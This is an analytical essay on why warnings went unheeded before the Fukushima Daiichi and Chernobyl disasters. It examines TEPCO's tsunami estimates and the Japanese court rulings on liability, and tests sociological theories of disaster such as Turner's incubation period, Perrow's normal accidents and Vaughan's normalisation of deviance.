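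### The estimates that TEPCO accepted

TEPCO and others estimated the tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi several times between the 1960s and 2009. The table gives the main estimates as reported by the IAEA, with heights measured from a reference level at the nearby port of Onahama.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tsunami from Chile in 1960 | 3.1 m | Put pumps at 4 m and main buildings at 10 or 13 m |
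| 1994 | Recalculation from past tsunamis | 3.5 m | Nothing |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' standard method | 5.7 m | Raised the pumps by 20 cm |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 m and about 5 m | Nothing |
| 2008 | Large earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | 8.4 to 10.2 m at the shore, up to 15.7 m on land | Asked for further study |
| 2008 | Jogan tsunami of 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 m | Asked for further study and looked for deposits |
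| 2009 | Standard method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised the pumps again |

When TEPCO applied for its first permit, Japan had no guideline for how large a tsunami a plant should be designed to withstand, so engineers used the highest water level on record. This was 3.122 metres, recorded at Onahama, 50 kilometres south of the plant, during the 1960 tsunami from Chile. TEPCO could have built the plant on higher ground, but chose an elevation of 10 metres for the first four units, mainly because a lower site made it cheaper to supply cooling water.

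The records covered only a few hundred years. They contained no large earthquake off Fukushima in the Japan Trench, where the floor of the Pacific slides under Japan, but that is weak evidence that none could happen there. If a stretch of trench produces a great earthquake once every 1,000 years on average, there is about a two in three chance that 400 years of records will contain none.

Engineers elsewhere had ways to allow for such gaps, which the IAEA recommended in a 1979 guide. They could assume that an earthquake somewhat larger than the largest on record would strike at the point nearest the plant. They could also use records from similar regions. Chile had an earthquake of magnitude 9.5 in 1960 and Alaska had one of 9.2 in 1964, both on the edge of the Pacific. TEPCO took into account the tsunami that the Chilean earthquake sent across the ocean, but did not consider whether a similar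 earthquake could happen off Fukushima. The IAEA argues that assuming a magnitude above 9 would have been defensible. But Japanese scientists did not think an earthquake of that size was credible in the Japan Trench, so the assumption was harder to make then than it looks in hindsight.

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers published the standard method for estimating tsunami heights in 2002. Engineers take its list of possible earthquakes, vary the position, depth and angle of each fault, simulate the resulting tsunamis on a computer and design for the highest. TEPCO ran 145 simulations. In the worst case, a slightly stronger version of an earthquake that struck off Fukushima in 1938 produced a tsunami of 5.7 metres. TEPCO gives the full range of its results from this method as 5.4 to 6.1 metres.

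This careful analysis covered only earthquakes already on the list, which included no source in the trench off Fukushima. Varying the angle of every listed fault could not reveal the missing source.

It was also doubtful that TEPCO's defences would withstand even the tsunami it had estimated. The pumps stood on ground 1.7 metres below the new estimate of 5.7 metres, and the IAEA could not tell whether the company had raised whole pumps or only their motors. Acton and Hibbs add that a wave can climb well above its height at the shore as it runs up a slope. TEPCO told the IAEA that this would make little difference to a 5.7-metre tsunami, but Acton and Hibbs doubted it and thought that even a tsunami of that size might have disabled the pumps.

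TEPCO made these calculations voluntarily, and NISA never reviewed them. Under the rules of the time, NISA could not force an existing plant to meet new requirements. The plant's permit was never changed. The IAEA and Acton and Hibbs both report that the official figure was still 3.1 metres in 2011, although the American Nuclear Society lists 5.7 metres as the level in the permit. The estimate had nearly doubled in 2002, and the main threat had moved from Chile to Japan's own coast, but NISA did not look into why.

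### The government's view of the trench

In 2002, a few months after the civil engineers' list, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench that could have made the list look out of date. The Headquarters, a government body created after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench from Sanriku, in the north, to Boso, near Tokyo, including the stretch off Fukushima.

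Other government experts did not adopt this view. The Central Disaster Management Council, which planned for disasters nationally, based its work on earthquakes that had happened repeatedly. It was unsure whether one could assume a tsunami source where no earthquake was on record. The disaster plans of Fukushima and neighbouring Ibaraki also left the source out. TEPCO could therefore point to several public bodies that disagreed with the Headquarters, and this disagreement became one of its main reasons for not acting.

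The two bodies did disagree, but they had different jobs. A council that plans evacuations and sea defences for a whole country has to concentrate on the disasters it considers most likely, while the owner of a nuclear plant has to consider much rarer ones. An earthquake that is too speculative to include in a town's evacuation map can still be likely enough to matter for a reactor's safety.

In July 2006, the month the flooding study group finished, TEPCO also presented a trial calculation of tsunami probability at an engineering conference. It put the chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at Fukushima Daiichi at between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year. By that estimate, such a tsunami would be at least ten times rarer than the floods French plants now have to withstand. TEPCO said that it was only testing a new method and did not regard the result as the actual frequency. A tsunami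 above 10 metres hit the plant less than five years later, which makes the estimate very hard to believe, though it does not prove it wrong.

### The Jogan tsunami of 869

In 869 a tsunami struck the coast north of where the plant now stands. According to a chronicle of the time, more than 1,000 people died. Researchers call it the Jogan tsunami and have traced it through the layers of sand it left inland. Acton and Hibbs report that Japanese scientists concluded from such layers that massive tsunamis had flooded the region about once every 1,000 years. By 2011, more than 1,100 years had passed since the Jogan tsunami.

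Researchers took much longer to locate the earthquake, and the evidence became more worrying for the plant as it improved. In 1990 they placed the earthquake off Sanriku, far to the north. By 2001 they had moved it south to Miyagi and estimated waves of about 2 to 4 metres on the Fukushima coast. In 2008 Kenji Satake, the tsunami scientist listed for the Kalpakkam workshop, and his colleagues proposed a source reaching from Miyagi to Fukushima, with a magnitude of up to 8.4.

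In December 2008, TEPCO calculated that the proposed source would produce a tsunami of 8.7 to 9.2 metres. The ground around the main buildings, at 10 metres, would stay dry, but the ground at the seawater pumps would be under nearly 5 metres of water, which was the situation NISA had warned about in 2006.

TEPCO then did its own search for Jogan sand deposits, drilling about 50 holes at five places on the Fukushima coast. It found deposits at the two northern places but none at the three southern ones. TEPCO considered this inconsistent with Satake's model and proposed more research. The lack of sand in the south was a fair reason to question the model's details, though sand can also wash away over a thousand years. The deposits in the north showed that the tsunami had reached Fukushima's coast.

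On 24 June 2009, with NISA officials present, a working group of experts reviewed TEPCO's interim report on earthquake safety. According to Miyasaka, one expert asked why the report did not mention the Jogan tsunami. TEPCO replied that there was little sign of damage from it and that it was a topic for research. The company thought the 1938 earthquake was a suitable basis for the design. Another member objected that the Jogan earthquake had probably had a magnitude of around 8.5. NISA's officials ended the exchange by promising that the final report would deal with the Jogan tsunami.

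NISA accepted the interim report four weeks later. The tsunami part of the final review was not due until 2016.

### TEPCO's calculation of 2008

In April and May 2008, TEPCO worked out what the government's 2002 assessment would mean for Fukushima Daiichi. The assessment gave a magnitude but no model of how the seabed would move, so TEPCO used a model of the 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake, which had struck more than 100 kilometres to the north and produced a tsunami that reached 38 metres.

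The IAEA confirms the figure of 15.7 metres. This is the height the water would reach on the south side of the site, where the flood would be 5.7 metres deep. On the northern side, where the ground is higher, the water would reach 13.7 metres. The tsunami would be 8.4 to 9.3 metres high at the seawater intakes in front of Units 1 to 4, and 10.2 metres high at those in front of Units 5 and 6.

Acton and Hibbs, writing in 2012, attribute the 2008 result to a repeat of the Jogan earthquake and argue that TEPCO should have followed it up at once because it concerned a real event. According to the IAEA's later and more detailed account, a repeat of Jogan gave about 9 metres, and the 15.7 metres came from a hypothetical earthquake that nobody had ever recorded off Fukushima. This makes TEPCO's hesitation about the higher figure easier to understand, but it does not explain why the company did so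 little about the lower one.

In 2011 the tsunami was about 13 metres high at the shore, and the water around Units 1 to 4 reached 11.5 to 15.5 metres. The earlier calculation was too low at the shore but almost exactly right for the deepest flooding around the main buildings. Some of this agreement was luck because, as TEPCO points out, the 2011 earthquake matched neither of the events it had considered. The fault that slipped covered about 500 by 200 kilometres, ten times the area TEPCO had assumed from the government's assessment. The ground at the plant also sank by about 0.66 metres, so the water had less far to climb.

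Experts disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the height of the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi. According to the IAEA, separate parts of the fault produced waves that reached the plant almost together and reinforced one another. At TEPCO's other Fukushima plant, 12 kilometres to the south, the waves did not coincide, and the tsunami was only about 9 metres high. The IAEA says nobody had realised the waves could reinforce one another in this way. Acton and Hibbs attribute the reinforcement to waves reflecting off the land, and say scientists understood this effect well.

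When TEPCO faced its decision in 2008, its own engineers had calculated a tsunami higher than 10 metres, the height above which water might reach its buildings. The cause of the earthquake hardly mattered to that decision, and the company did not need to predict a magnitude 9 earthquake to recognise the risk.

### Two years and nine months of further study

Miyasaka, citing the Asahi Shimbun newspaper, writes that TEPCO's upper management heard about the calculation in June 2008. The company decided to have the matter studied further. In June 2009, a year later, it asked the Society of Civil Engineers to work out a suitable earthquake model, for both the trench and the Jogan tsunami. In August 2010 it set up an internal working group on tsunami measures. The civil engineers were still reviewing the question when the tsunami arrived. (Acton and Hibbs thought that this review had apparently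 never taken place, but the IAEA reports that it was in progress.)

The IAEA lists TEPCO's reasons for making no temporary changes in the meantime:

- Nobody had recorded a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima.
- Every Japanese utility used the civil engineers' method.
- The national disaster council and the two prefectures had left out the source in the trench.
- Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude above 9 credible there.
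- The Jogan tsunami needed more research.

These are mostly good reasons to doubt the number, and it made sense to ask specialists about it. But they were little help in deciding how to run the plant while the specialists worked. If there was, say, a one in ten chance that the calculation was right, TEPCO had good reason to protect its pumps and generators before it knew the answer. The IAEA accepts that a review may take years, but says a company should judge at once whether a new finding is credible and how much harm could result, and take interim measures if necessary.

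TEPCO was poorly equipped to make that judgement. The IAEA found that the engineers and managers who evaluated tsunamis had no training in nuclear systems and did not realise that a flood could cut off all power and melt a core. They also did not tell the departments responsible for the plant's safety and design that a tsunami might rise far above ground level at the plant. The 2006 study group had already described what such a flood would do, so by 2008 TEPCO had both the tsunami estimate and a description of its consequences, but in different parts of the company.

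NISA learned of the results slowly. In September 2009 TEPCO told NISA officials orally that a tsunami might exceed 6 metres, and the officials gave no special instructions. In February 2011 NISA allowed Unit 1 to run for another ten years, after a review that concentrated on ageing equipment and did not reassess the danger from tsunamis. On 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake, TEPCO reported to NISA that a tsunami might exceed 10 metres.

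### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have spent years considering who, if anyone, was legally at fault for the accident. Their rulings are easy to misread because they deal with two separate issues. Foreseeability is whether the defendants could have predicted a tsunami large enough to cause the accident. Avoidability is whether the measures available to them would have prevented it. A defendant can escape liability if the tsunami was not foreseeable or if the accident was not avoidable.

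Most of the lawsuits by evacuees named both TEPCO and the state. TEPCO has generally had to pay, but Japanese law makes a nuclear operator compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, so the payments are weak evidence of what TEPCO could have foreseen. The harder question was whether the state should have forced TEPCO to act. In March 2018 the Tokyo District Court held both TEPCO and the state responsible and found that better precautions could have prevented the disaster.

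The Supreme Court settled the matter in the state's favour in June 2022. TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees* reports that the court found such a disaster neither foreseeable nor preventable. Courts that followed the ruling have relied mainly on the second finding, that the disaster could not have been prevented. When the Tokyo High Court reversed the 2018 decision against the state, the judge said the plant would have flooded even if the ministry had ordered a stronger seawall based on the tsunami estimate of the time. By that reasoning, the state would win even if its officials had foreseen a large tsunami.

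Later cases have gone the same way. Nippon.com's *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that on 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine group lawsuits in which high courts had ordered TEPCO to pay but cleared the state. On 2 September, the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 of 221 plaintiffs. According to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026), the court followed the 2022 ruling and cleared the state because there was a substantial possibility that the accident would have happened anyway. Another case ended in a settlement in August, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). In October, the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO to pay 212 residents a total of 63 million yen, according to Edaily's *日법원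 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상"* (2026).

The cases against TEPCO's executives depended much more on whether the flooding was foreseeable. Shareholders sued five of them in March 2012, demanding that they compensate the company for its losses. In July 2022, a month after the Supreme Court cleared the state, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay 13.321 trillion yen. The four were Katsumata, former president Masataka Shimizu, and former vice-presidents Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto. Fortune (2022) reports that the court found the fifth, Akio Komori, not responsible.

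The district court decided against the four on both issues. On foreseeability, it found the government's earthquake assessment "scientifically credible", according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). On avoidability, it considered watertight rooms instead of a seawall. The judges thought TEPCO could have finished this work in about two years, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), so work begun in June 2008 could have been done before the March 2011 tsunami. They noted that TEPCO had already made some rooms at Fukushima Daiichi watertight, and that other companies had done the same at their plants.

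This does not necessarily contradict the rulings that cleared the state. A tsunami larger than estimated can come over a seawall built to the estimated height, but a watertight door behind the wall may still keep the water out.

In March 2025 the Supreme Court finalized the acquittals of two TEPCO executives, Takekuro and Muto, in what TerraDaily describes as the only criminal trial to arise from the accident. According to a summary in VT News' *Japan Supreme Court Upholds TEPCO Execs' Acquittals Over Fukushima Disaster*, the court found that they could not have predicted such a tsunami.

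Three months later, on 6 June 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the shareholders' award. It too ruled on foreseeability, holding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami before the earthquake. SpaceWar reports that the court also rejected the shareholders' appeal for a larger award, 22 trillion yen. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

| Ruling | Whose responsibility | Foreseeability | Avoidability |
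|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | State | Reportedly no | No |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Four executives, civil | Yes | Yes |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Two executives, criminal | No | Not a reported ground |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Four executives, civil | No | Not a reported ground |
| Osaka District Court, September 2026 | State | Not a reported ground | Probably not |

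The Tokyo judges of 2022 and 2025 disagreed about how much weight to give the 2002 assessment. The executives had argued that the studies against them were not credible, and the High Court found in their favour. Although TEPCO had calculated a flood of 15.7 metres almost three years before the accident, the flood was "unforeseeable" in the legal sense that the judges thought the evidence too weak to make the executives personally liable for not acting on it. An engineer deciding whether to move a generator uphill could reasonably act on much weaker evidence than a court would need to find the executives liable.

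## Where each warning was lost, and the explanations offered

TEPCO's engineers had calculated a tsunami that would flood the company's buildings, and the company put off deciding how to respond. The Soviet warnings were lost at other points. The table shows how far each warning got through the five steps from event to repair. For the two foreign floods, it shows what happened in Japan, because France and India did repair at least some of what had failed at their own plants.

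| Warning | Recorded | Explained | Passed on | Decision to act | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leningrad, 1975 | Yes | Partly, but officially a bad tube | No, the ministry withheld it | Yes for fuel and power control, no for faster shutdown | Partial |
| Ignalina and Chernobyl, 1983 | Yes | Yes, within weeks | To the plants, but not to the operators | The designers announced a limit on withdrawing rods | None before the disaster |
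| Blayais, 1999, in Japan | Yes | Yes | To specialists | No | None |
| Madras, 2004, in Japan | Yes | Yes | To specialists, NISA and TEPCO | NISA made an oral request | TEPCO studied waterproofing its pumps |
| Japan's tsunami estimates, 2002 to 2009 | Yes | Experts disagreed | Late to NISA, and not to TEPCO's safety engineers | Deferred | TEPCO raised its pumps slightly |

People recorded all of these events and mostly explained them. Even after Leningrad, the ministry's engineers understood enough to ask for a faster shutdown system. Most of the warnings were lost later, when someone had to tell the right people or decide to spend money. A good explanation therefore has to account for why people who understood a danger did not act on it.

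### Secrecy and poor communication

Secrecy is the obvious explanation for Leningrad, where the ministry kept its findings from the people who would run Chernobyl. In a foreword to the 1992 volume, the IAEA's director general wrote that poor exchange of information among designers, operators and regulators was a critical factor in the disaster.

But secrecy explains the loss of one Soviet warning much better than it explains the loss of the others. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 was a public warning, and the American industry responded by changing how it trained operators and studied events at its plants. The director general wrote in the same foreword that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of that accident. The rod defect was not kept secret from the plants either, since the designers wrote to all of them about it in 1984.

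It explains almost nothing about Japan. Acton and Hibbs report that the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly rich countries that includes Japan, studied the Blayais flood between 1999 and 2001. Japanese industry officials told them that the country's safety experts knew about Blayais but did not rigorously re-examine their own plants. Belgium had access to the same information, and used it in a reassessment of its seven reactors in 2006 and 2007. (It had not carried out all the resulting recommendations by 2011 either.)

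The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that knowledge did not pass well between groups of specialists. Sugimoto writes that after the 2004 tsunami the Japanese government concentrated on reconstruction and early warning systems, and that few tsunami scientists noticed what had happened at the Indian plant. Japan's nuclear engineers did discuss it. At TEPCO, the staff who calculated tsunami heights did not know what a flood would do to a reactor. The Soviet Union had a similar gap between the physicists who understood the shutdown rods and the operators who used them.

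Even this explanation doesn't account for everyone. NISA's officials heard about the vulnerable pumps in 2006 but gave no written order, and TEPCO's senior managers reportedly heard about the tsunami calculation in June 2008.

### Treating the event as local

By blaming a badly made tube, the Soviet ministry treated a warning about every RBMK as a fault in one fuel channel. TEPCO's staff similarly used the zero rating for Madras as a reason not to investigate further. A 1991 pipe leak at Fukushima Daiichi could also seem to be a problem only with the pipe.

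This explanation fits the earlier warnings before both disasters but not the later ones, because by then nobody could reasonably think that the problem belonged to another plant. In 1984 the RBMK's designers accepted that the control rods in all these reactors could add reactivity, and TEPCO's 2008 calculation was about Fukushima Daiichi itself.

### Waiting for further study

TEPCO asked the civil engineers to study its tsunami estimate and was still waiting for the results when the tsunami arrived. In May 1976 the Soviet commission on RBMK safety likewise asked for more calculations and experiments on the effects of steam in the core. Fifteen years later, the Soviet commission whose report the IAEA reprinted wrote that the recommendations had "still not been implemented".

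Even the turbine test that ended in the Chernobyl disaster was overdue. The commission thought engineers should have run it before the reactor went into service, but Unit 4 started up in December 1983 without it. An attempt at Unit 3 in 1982 had already shown that the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough.

Some of these studies were worth doing. But the reactors kept running during them, so until the accident the owners lost nothing by waiting. Deferral describes how people failed to act, but it doesn't explain why they were content to wait.

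After each disaster, the authorities moved quickly to make repairs. Soviet authorities announced theirs within six weeks. According to Acton and Hibbs, NISA soon ordered coastal plants to build seawalls at least 15 metres high, and Japanese experts said it did so under political pressure, without working out how large a tsunami each site might face. The disasters had supplied new evidence, but the responses also showed that the authorities could act before the science was complete.

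### Cost and the pressure to produce

The Soviet commission in the IAEA volume wrote that bonuses and penalties encouraged plant staff to put electricity production ahead of safety. It found the same priority in the reactor's design. The RBMK had two emergency limits for low water in its steam drums, the vessels that separate steam from water, and operators had to switch between them as conditions changed. The designers rejected automatic switching because the water could fall far enough during a lesser emergency to shut the reactor down completely.

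Acton and Hibbs write that Japan's government and power companies also wanted to extend the lives of about twenty reactors that would be at least thirty years old by 2012 and produced about a third of the country's nuclear electricity. A review that reopened the question of tsunami defences could have delayed those extensions.

Cost is a reasonable explanation for the missing seawall at Fukushima Daiichi and the missing fast shutdown system at Chernobyl, but it is less convincing for cheap measures. Acton and Hibbs put EDF's flood work after Blayais at 110 million euros over seven years, or less than 6 million for each of its 19 sites. TEPCO could not assume its own costs would be as low, but watertight doors and sealed pipe openings would have cost far less than a new seawall. Adding a warning about fully withdrawn rods to the Soviet plants' operating procedures would have cost almost nothing.

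### Dependent regulators and the claim of capture

In the IAEA volume, INSAG concluded that the Soviet regulator had not worked as an independent check on safety. It thought an independent review of the RBMK would surely have revealed the design's defects. A review would probably have revealed some of them, but engineers had already found the rod defect by measuring it. The country needed a regulator that could stop the reactors until someone fixed the rods. Instead, the regulators had approved Unit 4's design even though it broke the safety rules of the time.

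In July 2012, an investigation commission set up by the Japanese parliament blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The commission argued that the power companies knew more than the regulators and used this advantage to delay or weaken new rules.

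Acton and Hibbs give some reasons this could happen. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Senior regulators went on to well-paid jobs at power companies, a practice called *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"). Industry experts also went to work for JNES, NISA's technical support body, and an expert on loan may hesitate to criticise the company he will return to. Acton and Hibbs suspect that NISA's dependence on industry did more harm than its dependence on the government. JNES apparently never used the civil engineers' tsunami method to check the companies' results.

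Capture is hard to distinguish from ignorance. A regulator that does nothing may have seen the danger and given way to the industry, or it may not have seen the danger at all. NISA's behaviour in 2006 looks more like capture, since its officials understood the danger but only made an oral request. But Acton and Hibbs conclude that neither NISA nor TEPCO pressed the issue because neither believed an extreme tsunami was a serious threat. Both explanations may be true, since people who depend on an industry have little reason to look for evidence that its plants are unsafe.

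The Soviet regulator was weak because the state had never made it independent, rather than because an industry had captured it. Dependence is therefore a better general explanation than capture. But an independent regulator doesn't guarantee quick repairs. France had one, and the flood works there were still unfinished in 2011.

### The price of admitting a risk

A company that has told the public its plant is safe may find it hard to announce an improvement, because people will ask why the plant needs one. The Japanese parliamentary commission thought this problem had affected both TEPCO and its regulators. TEPCO feared that new safety rules would weaken its position in lawsuits, and the regulators had committed themselves to the idea that the plants were already safe.

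There is other evidence of how much these assurances mattered. According to Acton and Hibbs, Japanese power companies face unlimited liability for nuclear accidents, apparently at their own request, to show local people how confident they were. In the Soviet Union, the commission in the IAEA volume complained that senior designers had made plant staff complacent by repeatedly calling the RBMK extremely safe.

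This explanation accounts for why even cheap measures were not taken, which cost cannot explain. A written warning to Soviet operators about the emergency button would have been an admission that the reactor broke the safety rules. Because NISA made its request orally, opponents of nuclear power had no document to quote. These motives are inferred, though, and an official may speak rather than write simply because it is quicker.

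Past assurances of safety did not stop every Japanese company from making improvements. The owner of the Tokai-2 plant had presumably told its neighbours that the plant was safe, but it was already improving its tsunami defences when the tsunami came.

### Knowledge without authority

The Soviet commission also found that no law governed nuclear power in the Soviet Union, and that each organisation was responsible only for its own part of the work. It wrote in the IAEA volume that this separated decisions from responsibility for them. This happened with the rod defect, because the designers did not run the plants and the plants could not change the reactor without the designers.

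Something similar happened in Japan, although the law there did make TEPCO responsible for its plant. Some officials told Acton and Hibbs that NISA had no authority to impose tsunami standards on existing plants, while some industry executives said it did. A foreign expert who had reviewed the Japanese system thought this confusion let each side blame the other. Within TEPCO, the people who had the tsunami estimate were not in charge of reactor safety.

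I think this and the consequences of admitting a risk are the best general explanations. They fit warnings that people had understood and passed on, and they fit cheap repairs as well as expensive ones.

### Was the disaster "made in Japan"?

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary commission, gave a broader explanation in his preface to the English edition of its report. He called Fukushima a disaster "made in Japan" and traced it to habits he considered part of Japanese culture, including obedience, reluctance to question authority, loyalty to the group and insularity. Some of the Japanese officials and executives Acton and Hibbs interviewed similarly described a cultural bias against discussing worst cases openly.

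Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who specialises in Japan, objected in the *Financial Times* that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it. This is a good point about blame, but it doesn't show that the cultural explanation is false.

Evidence from other Japanese plants is a stronger objection to blaming national culture for Fukushima. An engineer at another company, Tohoku Electric, insisted on building the Onagawa plant on higher ground, and his managers agreed. Some Japanese safety experts told Acton and Hibbs that TEPCO's own management was at least partly to blame, and accused it of tolerating or encouraging cover-ups. National culture also cannot easily explain why an industry that prepared so carefully for earthquakes prepared so poorly for tsunamis.

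Foreign plants had some of the same weaknesses. After Fukushima, European regulators found that their countries did not require plants to have an alternative to their ultimate heat sink. The Soviet Union did not share Japan's culture, but it also had obedient operators and unquestioned experts. Deference probably made it harder for people at TEPCO and NISA to object, but it is common in large organisations everywhere.

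### Turner's incubation period

Sociologists have tried to explain why organisations so often overlook warnings. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner examined public inquiries into three disasters and looked for what they had in common. He expanded this work into a book, *Man-Made Disasters*, in 1978.

Turner argued that a disaster begins long before anyone is hurt. People start with accepted beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. During an "incubation period", events that contradict these beliefs build up without anyone noticing or understanding them. Eventually something triggers the disaster and shows that the beliefs were wrong, and people revise them after the rescue. *Man-made disasters* (Pidgeon and O'Leary, 2000) applies this model to modern accidents and gives Chernobyl as an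 example of technology and organisational failings acting together.

The retrospective *Barry Turner* quotes Turner's reasons why people miss warnings. They hold rigid beliefs, dismiss complaints from outsiders, struggle with complicated information, don't follow regulations, which may be out of date or unknown to them, and are reluctant to fear the worst. They may also focus on a "decoy", a real problem that distracts them from a bigger one.

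The decoy is Turner's most useful idea here, because the other theories would not lead us to look for one. In Japan, the decoy was earthquakes. Acton and Hibbs report that much of NISA's funding went to earthquake safety. The Nuclear Safety Commission first mentioned tsunamis in its guidelines in 2006, in a guide about earthquakes, and no tsunami experts helped write that part. At Soviet plants, the decoy was uneven power, a real danger that drew operators' attention away from the emergency rods.

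Turner's model explains what happened next less well. His incubating events go unnoticed or misunderstood, but the Kurchatov Institute noticed the rod defect and described it clearly. Turner did recognise that power matters, and in a passage the retrospective quotes, he wrote that powerful organisations can "specify the kinds of hazard that they recognize". This better describes the Soviet designers, who knew about the defect and could decide how seriously others took it.

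The sociologist John Downer argues that some disasters are not failures of foresight. His *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) discusses a 1988 Aloha Airlines flight on which a large piece of a Boeing 737's fuselage tore away in the air. The aircraft's designers believed that any tear would stay small, because they had divided the metal skin into small panels with straps to stop cracks from spreading. Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one that results from a well-founded belief that turns out to be false.

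Downer's argument is a good objection to a theory of all disasters. It has some force for Fukushima Daiichi, where Japanese scientists had reasons to doubt that a magnitude 9 earthquake could happen, although TEPCO's own calculation was enough of a warning without assuming one that large. It has even less force for Chernobyl, because after the 1983 measurements nobody had good reason to believe that the rods would always reduce the reactor's power.

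### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable however well people run the system. He was describing systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways nobody expects. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so closely that operators have little chance to intervene. Perrow argued that if a system has both properties, several small failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster, which he called a normal accident, or system accident.

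His main example was Three Mile Island. As Downer retells it, the accident involved several faults, none remarkable by itself. Moisture leaking from a blocked filter interrupted the flow of cooling water. The backup valves happened to be closed, and a tag hid the light that would have shown the operators this. A relief valve then malfunctioned, and its indicator light was wrong.

If an accident is normal in Perrow's sense, there should be no useful warning beforehand, because the small faults that will matter look just like the thousands that won't. Perrow differs most from Turner on this point, and the warnings before both disasters are evidence against treating them as normal accidents. The RBMK's void coefficient and control rods were serious defects that specialists had already identified. At Fukushima Daiichi, one flood disabled the pumps and power supplies much as the 2006 study group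 had described. Perrow classed failures that spread along a predictable path like this separately, as component failure accidents.

In later work quoted in *Barry Turner*, Perrow wrote that only a few disasters would be normal accidents, and that the "vast majority" would have organisational and ultimately sociocultural causes. His theory still helps explain one mistake at Chernobyl. Specialists thought the conditions that made the rods dangerous would never occur together, which is easy to believe about a system whose parts interact in ways you haven't studied.

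The strongest criticism of Perrow is in the 1997 edition of *Man-Made Disasters*, which Nick Pidgeon completed after Turner's death. It argues that complexity and coupling are hard to apply in practice and probably not independent of each other. It also calls Perrow's account too deterministic, because he attributes accidents mainly to the structure of the technology. Fukushima Daiichi supports this criticism, since Units 5 and 6 were also complex, tightly coupled reactors, but an air-cooled generator kept their cores from melting.

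Perrow pointed out that accident investigators study the systems that failed and ignore similar ones that didn't. His criticism also applies to Turner and to the comparison made here. An organisation with rigid beliefs and a dependent regulator may run for decades without a disaster, and nobody will investigate why.

### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

Diane Vaughan, another American sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time, engineers investigated and found a reason to think the damage was tolerable, and the flights continued. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", which Downer summarises as the gradual acceptance of warning signals.

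On this account, people make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable, and every safe flight makes the next decision easier. Nobody needs to hide anything or knowingly take a large risk. If this is right, we should expect a history of repeated warning events that did no great harm, and a standard that slipped as people got used to them.

Operators at Soviet plants reportedly saw alarms after scrams and dismissed them as false, and crews at Leningrad routinely broke rules to protect output. Soviet specialists quoted in the IAEA volume complained that the project's scientific managers had ignored repeated signs of the large void effect in running reactors. Representatives of the organisation responsible for the reactor's science later admitted that years of running military reactors without accidents had wrongly convinced them that correct written instructions were enough to keep a reactor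 safe.

Fukushima Daiichi is a poorer fit because the plant had not survived a series of tsunami floods that its staff could get used to. The closest equivalent is that each time the standard method gave a higher expected tsunami, TEPCO raised its pumps a little and considered the plant safe. But TEPCO doubted the much higher estimates of 2008 and asked for more research, rather than coming to see them as normal.

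Perrow was again the most forceful critic. According to *Barry Turner*, he belonged to the sociologists who emphasise power and interests over culture. He thought Vaughan had overstated culture's role in the Challenger decision, in which managers overruled engineers who opposed the launch. The same objection applies to the rods. The Kurchatov Institute objected to the defect within weeks rather than gradually getting used to it, but the chief designer, who had the power to change the rods, did not change them.

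### Safety culture

INSAG introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl. The term meant the dedication to safety that everyone involved with a nuclear plant should have, and this dedication depends mainly on managers' attitudes. In 1992 INSAG concluded in the IAEA volume that the disaster resulted from a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including its designers and regulators.

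If attitudes were the problem, the same organisation should also have been careless about matters unrelated to the disaster, and there is evidence of this in both countries. Chernobyl's staff ran Unit 4 for about eleven hours with its emergency cooling system disconnected. INSAG thought this had no effect on the accident but saw it as a sign of a poor safety culture. In Japan, TEPCO's top executives resigned in 2002 after the company and NISA confirmed that plant staff had falsified reports to regulators for more than a decade, according to Acton and Hibbs. At Fukushima Daiichi, someone had falsified the results of a leak test on a reactor containment, the enclosure meant to hold in radioactive material. Staff at other Japanese companies had also deceived regulators, though apparently less often.

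Explanations based on safety culture can easily become circular. If the only evidence of a poor safety culture is that people ignored a danger, the culture can't also explain why they ignored it. The falsified reports help because they are separate evidence about TEPCO's culture, but they don't explain why the company neglected tsunamis in particular.

In later work quoted in *Barry Turner*, Turner described organisations as collections of smaller cultures, and distinguished the culture managers promote from the one people create through their work. This suggests that TEPCO's tsunami specialists and reactor engineers could both have been conscientious and still have failed to tell each other what they knew.

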